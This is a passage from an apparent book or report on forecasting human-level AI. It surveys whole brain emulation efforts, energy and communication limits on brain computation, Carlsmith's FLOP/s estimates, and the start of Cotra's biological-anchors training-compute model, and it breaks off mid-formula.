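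Sandberg and Bostrom set out this plan after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They distinguished an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the results. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

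Human-level AI corresponds roughly to what Sandberg and Bostrom called a "species generic" emulation, which can do and learn whatever people typically can but doesn't have to reproduce a particular person. Copying an individual is harder, because the emulation must also keep most of that person's memories and skills.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concedes that emulation takes some understanding. Researchers have to know which features of a neuron they need to record, and enough about the whole brain to tell when a simulation is going wrong. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop behind the paper, thought the plan left out too much here. In *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that it wasn't really a roadmap. It dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure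 and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out what an unknown component does. An image of a synapse shows its position and size, but not how strongly a signal there affects the receiving cell, or how that effect changes with use.

### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how detailed the copy had to be, so they estimated the requirements at several levels. The table gives six of those levels, for a human brain running at normal speed. A compartment is a piece of a neuron small enough for the program to treat conditions inside it as uniform.

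| Level | What the program tracks | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between groups | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections between neurons | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolism | Also 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
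| Proteins | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The computing requirement grows so fast because finer detail multiplies several things at once. A model of single molecules has 10^10 times as many items to track as a spiking network. It also needs 10^12 times as many steps per second, because the steps must be shorter than the fastest event in the model, and molecules move far faster than neurons fire. Each item takes about 100 times as much arithmetic per step. Together these make a factor of 10^24. (The table shows a factor of 10^25 because the roadmap's figure for the spiking network is ten times lower than its inputs imply. At ten operations per connection, 10^15 connections and 1,000 steps come to 10^19.)

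Memory grows more slowly. Going from a spiking network to electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing but only a quarter more memory.

Copying a brain at any of the coarser levels works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large, slow events don't depend on the details of small, fast ones. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate a chip by tracking its 0s and 1s without modelling the currents in its transistors. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls affect large ones, and if the brain were like that at every scale, emulation would be infeasible.

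In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought the level of detail needed was between spiking networks and metabolism, which implies a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic, and two others thought an early emulation might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. Early emulations could well need more detail than later ones, because their builders wouldn't yet know what they could leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiology is enough, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century.

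A more recent estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues is much lower, at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for one mouse neuron. The range covers both point neurons and neurons with five compartments. The whole mouse brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single modern graphics processor can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. If human neurons have the same requirements, 86 billion of them would need 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and up to 2,600 terabytes. This is far below the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s, partly because the roadmap's figure is based on 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five, though nobody has shown that five are enough.

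### Brain-sized simulations

Several groups have built simulations on the scale of an animal or human brain. The slowdown in the table is the number of seconds the computer took to simulate one second of activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM "cat-scale" cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | Over 600 |
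| RIKEN and partners, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Yamazaki's cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | About 30 |
| Human cortex, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Not yet known |

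Izhikevich's program needed only 27 ordinary processors because it regenerated its wiring instead of storing it. Simulating one second took 50 days. He reported that the network produced rhythms like those of a real brain. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex later used a similar technique, described on NVIDIA's developer website, to fit a model of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, onto a single graphics processor. The model had previously needed a supercomputer.

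A simulation can regenerate its wiring instead of storing it only if a rule and some random numbers produced that wiring. Nobody knows a rule that would regenerate the wiring of a particular person's brain, so an emulation would have to store it.

IBM's simulation caused a public quarrel. Dharmendra Modha's group announced that it had exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who was leading a rival project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call this a hoax. He objected that the model's neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a large number of them. He was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but he assumed that the missing detail matters, which the workshop participants couldn't agree on. A more basic problem was that nobody had mapped the wiring of a cat's cortex,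 so even with perfect model neurons the network would not have had the connections of any actual cat.

The 2013 run on the K computer tested how large a network the software could handle. The team connected the neurons at random and did not try to reproduce any behaviour. The network had about a hundredth of the roadmap's 10^15 connections, so by the roadmap's estimate it should have needed 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s to run in real time. The K computer could do about 10^16, so the simulation should have run at most ten times slower than real time, but it ran 2,400 times slower. Much of the difference was probably time spent fetching data and passing spikes between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

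Tadashi Yamazaki and his colleagues tested their model of the human cerebellum on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The firing rate of the simulated Purkinje cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range recorded in animals.

For the Digital Twin Brain, Lu and colleagues used scans of living people to estimate how many neurons each three-millimetre cube of the brain contains and how the cubes connect. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans taken while people judged pictures. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex, and the model could also be trained to predict the emotional ratings people gave the pictures, with a correlation of 0.66. These correlations are weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the team had fitted it to scans of this type. Each point in such a scan also averages hundreds of thousands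 of neurons, so very different neural activity could match equally well. The model had about half as many synapses as the lowest of the common estimates for a human brain.

The mouse cortex that a Japanese and American team simulated on Fugaku has more detailed neurons but no body to control. The most ambitious plan is for JUPITER, a German supercomputer that performs about 10^18 FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. Futurism reported that a team including Markus Diesmann had shown that a network the size of the human cortex could run on JUPITER, but had not yet run the full simulation. Diesmann expects the simulation to be informative because large networks can do things that small ones can't. It will still lack the wiring of a real human cortex, which nobody has mapped.

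### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain by the late 2020s. He meant that they would have working models of what each region does, which requires more understanding than copying the brain but less computing. He pointed out that brain scanners were improving exponentially and that researchers already had models of some regions, including several that process sound. He also argued that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be.

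Markram, who had started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, was bolder. In 2009 he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with an announced budget of about a billion euros. The project's best-known aim was to simulate the whole human brain.

Blue Brain used rules to fill the gaps in its data. Its researchers placed model neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of rat cortex at the densities that anatomists had measured. They adjusted the ion channels until each type of cell fired as real cells did in recordings. Then they put synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, and removed enough of them to match the density in real tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the largest model, which Blue Brain's researchers published in 2024. It has 4.2 million neurons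 and 14.2 billion synapses, and represents 36 cubic millimetres of cortex. Its spontaneous activity resembles that of living tissue, and the researchers reproduced several laboratory experiments in it.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this procedure gives a brain that is realistic only statistically. The model has about the right number of connections, but they aren't the connections of any actual rat. A good match to recordings doesn't remove the doubt, because circuits with very different settings can behave almost identically, as Prinz and colleagues found with the crab's stomach rhythm. The researchers also ran some odd tests, using simulated whisker movements on a model of a part of the cortex that doesn't handle the whiskers.

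Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the Human Brain Project in 2014, many of them because they thought it was too early to simulate the whole brain. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it turned to brain atlases, shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros, without having simulated a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Markram's teams had to invent much of the biological detail in his projects, although he had criticised IBM for leaving such detail out.

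### The worm that resisted

Researchers have still not emulated *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, even though an ordinary computer can easily simulate 302 neurons, which is all the worm has. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. Researchers published the worm's connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs.

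The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans left out most of what a simulation needs. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, but not how strong they were or, in many cases, whether they excited or inhibited the receiving cell. Many of the worm's neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the simplest spiking models don't fit them. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings from only a few of its cell types. Recording many neurons at once is also hard, because they shift under the microscope as the worm moves and bends.

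Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that drift between cells and change how they respond. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because of these molecules.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the entire worm, began in 2011. By 2018 its simulated worm could make basic crawling movements, but the body sent no information back to the neurons. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues presented BAAIWorm, which includes this feedback and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It came nearly four decades after the first wiring diagram, however, and reproduces only this one behaviour. It models 136 neurons in detail, fewer than half of the worm's total.

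One could ignore the mechanism and train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's neural activity, as Simeon and colleagues did with recordings from 284 worms. Their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps. Based on how the error fell with more data, they would need recordings from some 8,400 worms to reach 180 steps, or about two minutes.

### What scanning would cost

For larger animals, even the wiring is mostly unmapped. Researchers have complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. But in the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and its images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Kurzweil's deadline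 is now very close, and so little has been mapped that it is extremely unlikely anyone will meet it by mapping the brain.

Existing electron microscopes could image a whole brain, given enough of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest ones now in use, and that imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000. The human brain images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), about 300,000 times the 8,000 terabytes that the roadmap allowed for running the resulting spiking network.

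People then have to proofread the software's tracing of neurons and correct its mistakes. When the human sample was published, experts had proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. At that speed, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. Better software cut the average time for the fruit fly from 11 hours per neuron in 2018 to 19 minutes in 2021. A 2023 estimate for the mouse still put proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost, but Zanichelli and colleagues think the newest methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

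They estimate that a reconstructed neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the bill would be

70 million × $100 = $7 billion for a mouse, and

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion for a person.

These sums may be too low for present methods, since mammal neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to cost between a hundred million and billions of dollars. A $1 billion programme would cost about $14 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $1.2 trillion, so the price per neuron would have to fall much further for a human scan than for a mouse scan.

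Hardware for coarse brain simulation has arrived well before the data needed for it. A computer can already hold a network with as many neurons as a person has, but the network's builders must guess nearly all the connections and the properties of the cells.

### The case for starting small

Emulation researchers mostly accept this and conclude that the field should collect the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress may be poor evidence of how hard it is. They propose starting with the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly, and recording the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same individual animals. Researchers could then find out which details matter by leaving some out of the model and seeing what goes wrong.

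Work on the fruit fly is somewhat encouraging for copying a brain in software. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 127,000 neurons from the fly's connectome. They used the same simple spiking model for every cell and predicted from brain images which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The only number they had to adjust was the synapse strength, which was the same throughout the model. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent agreed with experiments.

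This result is much better than one would expect if every chemical detail mattered. However, feeding and grooming rely on circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. The model's neurons also stay silent unless stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model omits learning and most of the chemical signals that alter a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or has just mated.

Training can supply some of the missing parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and estimated the unknown properties of its cells by training it to detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond to movement in particular directions, as their counterparts in the fly do. Training worked poorly when the model had the wrong wiring. This method needs fewer measurements than copying the circuit directly, but researchers have to know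 what the circuit is for.

For mammals, the plan is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply that knowledge to scans of larger brains. Microscopes can scan a preserved brain over several years, whereas recordings have to come from a living animal, and the light used for recording scatters too much in tissue to reach most of a mouse's neurons. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons at once, around 1 per cent of the brain, but at only two images a second.

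In people, researchers can record at most a few hundred single neurons at a time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the whole brain at this resolution will never be possible. The builders of a human emulation would therefore have to judge it mainly by its behaviour. That is an acceptable test for human-level AI, which only has to do what people can do. But if the emulation failed, its behaviour would do little to show which of its trillions of connections were wrong.

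## Energy and communication limits, and Carlsmith's combined estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s because nobody knows how much detail a copy needs. The brain's energy use provides a limit that doesn't depend on the level of detail. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and some operations require a minimum amount of energy in any machine. Dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives the maximum number of such operations it can perform each second.

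### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value, say 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, but the laws of physics don't allow the difference between them simply to vanish, so it ends up in the surroundings as heat. Body temperature is 310 kelvins, so the minimum is

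1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit,

and a 20-watt brain, which uses 20 joules a second, can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

This figure is rough because Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Sandberg's 2016 ceiling was higher, at 1.6 × 10^22, because he put the energy per bit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. That energy figure is probably a mistake, since it results from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm.

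Ordinary processors erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. For example, a computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 loses the information about which two numbers it added. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses this to convert the ceiling on bit erasures into FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased a single bit, 20 watts would support at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The ceiling falls to about 10^21 at 8 bits per FLOP, and to about 10^19 with current multiplier circuits, which by this estimate erase hundreds of bits per operation.

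The ceiling doesn't apply to operations that erase nothing. A computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to restore its memory to the starting state. Carlsmith notes that, in theory, a machine could do arbitrarily complicated computations this way with very few erasures if it used a manageable amount of extra computing and memory. If the brain did this, a conventional computer might need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match it.

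Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues, who estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If the whole brain is that inefficient, its 20 watts can power only about 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 elementary steps a second. Several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits it could erase each second. Carlsmith also thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed that ceiling, partly in deference to them and partly because several arguments about the brain's algorithms and hardware seemed plausible and other methods gave lower figures. He found the algorithmic arguments weaker than the hardware ones, which concern how much energy the brain uses for the work that one FLOP would replace but don't rely very directly on Landauer's principle.

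### What a nerve impulse costs

One can get a much lower ceiling by using the energy that a nerve impulse actually takes, as Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, did. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, called a node of Ranvier, and the impulse jumps from one gap to the next. At each jump a stretch of membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The energy is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts:

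½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

That is more than a million times the minimum for erasing a bit. He took the brain's power as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of the energy does no useful computing. The brain can then afford

10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. He reasoned that people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which gives a signal time to cross at most 100 synapses. In that time it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so the upper limit is also 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

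This last step is the weakest. Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but an axon branches, and a single impulse reaches thousands of synapses at once. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 1,000 outgoing connections would need a metre of axon. If synapses are closer together, each jump produces more synapse operations and the ceiling rises. The ceiling also limits only the number of signals. If each signal sets off 50 operations, as Sarpeshkar thought, the brain could perform 10^17 operations a second within Merkle's energy budget.

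Merkle also multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16. The energy figure is a fifth of that, although he described it as only slightly smaller, and by his own reckoning it would limit the average synapse to two impulses a second. Lennie later lowered the estimated firing rate because of the brain's limited energy supply. Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

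### Moving data

Merkle thought of measuring how far impulses travel because moving signals is a major limit on computers too. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a benchmark for a supercomputer's communication performance. The machine builds a huge random graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). It then follows the edges outwards from a starting node until it has reached every node it can, and does this for 64 starting nodes. The arithmetic is trivial, so most of the time goes on fetching the next node's record, which may be in another processor's memory.

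AI Impacts applied the measure to the brain by treating neurons as nodes, synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as a traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

AI Impacts presented this approach as a relatively independent complement to estimates of the brain's computing, but it is less independent than that suggests because it uses the same inputs as counts of synapse operations. Its advantage is that it only requires asking whether a computer could deliver as many messages as the brain, without deciding how many FLOP a spike is equivalent to.

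Moving data is probably the harder part. As a computer grows, the number of fast connections it needs rises faster than the number of processors. Fetching and sending data probably accounted for much of the delay in the K computer's brain simulation. AI Impacts estimated from Lennie's figures that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals, and argued that natural selection would have favored brains that used those resources for something else if communication mattered little.

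The largest benchmark graphs had 2 × 10^12 nodes, twenty times the number of neurons in the brain, but only 32 links per node on average. A neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts thought that the total number of links mattered more than the number per node, and that random graphs should be harder to search than a brain, where many connections are local.

In November 2014 the top machine on this benchmark, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the range for the brain. At the time, matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years and drop below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

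Top supercomputers of that period performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. At that ratio, JUPITER, with 10^18 FLOP/s, would reach about 2 × 10^15 TEPS, roughly three times the upper estimate for the brain. The true number is probably lower, because arithmetic has tended to improve faster than communication, but even a tenth of 2 × 10^15 TEPS would fall within the range estimated for the brain.

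One can also use the ratio in reverse to convert the brain's TEPS into 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, assuming that the brain balances arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do. Carlsmith also reports a comparison by Christiano, who judged that the V100 graphics processor can move data at least as well as the brain, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two results differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000, so the choice of computer affects the answer more than the uncertainty about the brain does.

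### Carlsmith's four methods

For his study, Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and sorted all these approaches into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts, and the functional method scales up from programs that do the same job as one brain region. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, and the communication method uses comparisons like the two above.

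| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Erasing bits on 20 watts | At most 7 × 10^21 |
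| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. It rests on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out everything else, so he estimated how much computation producing them would take.

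The first item is signals arriving at synapses. Carlsmith allowed for 10^13 to 10^15 of these per second, at 1 to 100 FLOP each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The second is deciding when each neuron fires. This can take as much computation as the first, even though each neuron has thousands of synapses, because a program may have to update every neuron at every time step whether or not a signal has arrived. The simplest unit in an artificial neural network takes one FLOP per update, so 10^11 of them need 10^13 FLOP/s if each is updated every 10 milliseconds. A spiking model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how charged particles crossing the membrane produce a spike, take 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thought running these equations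 for every neuron would be more than the job required.

The computation needed for learning was harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. In many models a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the recent firing of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Lennie's estimate that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy is also evidence for a modest figure. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOP per signal would probably cover learning too.

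Carlsmith expected the brain's other forms of signalling to add little. Chemicals that diffuse between cells act slowly and on whole groups, and a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, but on one estimate each uses only 3 per cent as much energy. Direct electrical contacts are harder to dismiss, because a program that updates them 1,000 times a second does as much work for one contact as for 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second. He left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, which is a rather weak reason.

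For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs only 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. His middle estimate supposes that recognising images as well as a person does takes 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's:

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15, or 10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16.

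He called these inputs "very made-up", but they show that a total far above 10^17 requires fairly extreme values.

### His conclusion

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform any task a human brain can perform. He didn't regard 10^17 as a maximum, but he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His median for the kind of brain model he had studied most closely was also around 10^15. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower.

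Carlsmith's estimates assume that someone has the right software, and he did not estimate how hard it would be to create. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of his mechanistic range, but he warned that his figures did not mean that machines as capable as the brain would arrive soon. Other researchers have since used 10^15 FLOP/s as a starting point for estimating training compute, which is a separate quantity.

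### Too low or too high?

Some of the neuroscientists he consulted thought he was leaving out too much. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, doubted that very simplified neurons would be enough and preferred to assume the worst case until someone showed which details could be left out. He also warned that the successes of simple models may be misleading, because the systems nobody has managed to model may be the ones that need more detail. Erik De Schutter said that many common simplifications had no solid scientific basis and were just "the way we do things". Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are far more numerous than its synapses.

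Carlsmith accepted that these possibilities were open, but argued that a neuroscientist deciding what to study and a person betting on the result need different standards. No evidence now available will satisfy someone who assumes that the brain is extremely complicated and demands proof that it isn't, but being unable to rule out a high figure doesn't make it the best guess. He answered Larson's warning about simple models by saying that researchers may have had most success with the senses and muscles because the inputs and outputs there are easiest to measure. This seems a fair defence of his median, but it is less reassuring about the chance of a much higher requirement, particularly as he admitted that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

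Carlsmith's numbers date from 2020, and Coefficient Giving now warns that some of the content may be outdated. The 2025 figures from Zanichelli and colleagues imply 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain, which is around the top of his range. This doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low, because he expected simpler models of the neuron to be adequate.

Others thought even the middle of his range might be too high. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. The brain evolved under tight limits on volume and energy and was never redesigned from scratch, so engineers might find something more efficient. The mechanistic method also gives overestimates for computers, since simulating a chip's components takes far more computing than the chip itself can do. Anthony Zador thought it was adequate to model a neuron as adding up its inputs and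 firing at a threshold, or something similar. Christiano found it hard to think of any task where the extra detail in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be useful. Carlsmith found the case for lower figures stronger than the case for higher ones.

Several experts argued that neurons can't be doing anything very complicated because so little information goes in and out of them. According to Markus Meister, a whole person's movements also convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. Carlsmith pointed out that a short input and a short output can still require an enormous amount of computation in between. For example, factoring one number of about 800 bits, which cryptographers had set as a challenge, took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons don't appear to do this kind of calculation, and Carlsmith suspected that the experts' argument was a good one, but he didn't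 know how to get a figure in FLOP/s from it.

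## The computing power needed for training

Even with a computer as fast as the brain, somebody has to produce the program. The most capable programs of 2020 came from training, and nobody could have written equally capable ones by hand. Forecasters therefore began to ask how many operations it would take to train a system with human abilities, as well as how many per second it would take to run one.

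Most earlier forecasts left out the computing power needed for training. In 1988 Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critical essay written as imaginary dialogues with forecasters, begins with this projection. He complains, among other things, that Moravec ignored training.

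### A lifetime and an evolution

Turing traced an adult mind to its state at birth and its later learning. One can estimate how much computation went into each, and the learning is the easier case. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, multiplied Carlsmith's figure by a billion seconds. That is about 32 years, which she took as the time from birth to a person's most productive age:

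10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

The state at birth came from natural selection. The corresponding sum counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the rate, Cotra used nematodes, the tiny worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10^21 worms, the sum is

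10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Leaving out larger animals affects the estimate less than one might expect. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and people existed for only a tiny part of the period.

The Fugaku supercomputer could perform the 10^24 operations of the lifetime estimate in a month. It would need about eight million billion years for the evolutionary total, which is roughly how long evolutionary engineering would take on the same machine without shortcuts.

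Cotra had spent less time on her evolution estimate than on any of the others. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* checked it against the energy available to animals and got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below her figure. Critics have objected that she counted the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their surroundings, which a computer rerun of evolution would also require. Simulating the surroundings could add almost nothing or raise the total to as much as 10^60 FLOP, depending on how detailed the simulation must be.

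Engineers should be able to do better than natural selection, though. Cotra pointed out that food and space determined how many animals there were, so populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival also depends partly on luck, which makes it a noisy test of intelligence. In 2019 DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used that much in less than a second, so if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

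### From the size of a network to its training need

The two totals differ by a factor of 10^17. Most of Cotra's report concerns estimates between them, based on how much computation it would take to train a brain-sized neural network with the methods of 2020.

She was estimating the requirement for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would raise economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 per cent a year to 30. She thought this would take a machine that could replace workers in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of scientific research, so her bar is somewhat higher than human-level AI.

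Her calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the running compute. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's.
2. Estimate the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she assumed 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
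3. Estimate how many examples the network has to learn from. Larger networks need more. Judging from existing systems, she thought that the number rises with the 0.8 power of the parameter count, so that ten times as many parameters need about 6.3 times as many examples.
4. Estimate how long each example lasts. Cotra called this the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience, in seconds at human speed, needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse.

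Multiplying these together gives

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8,

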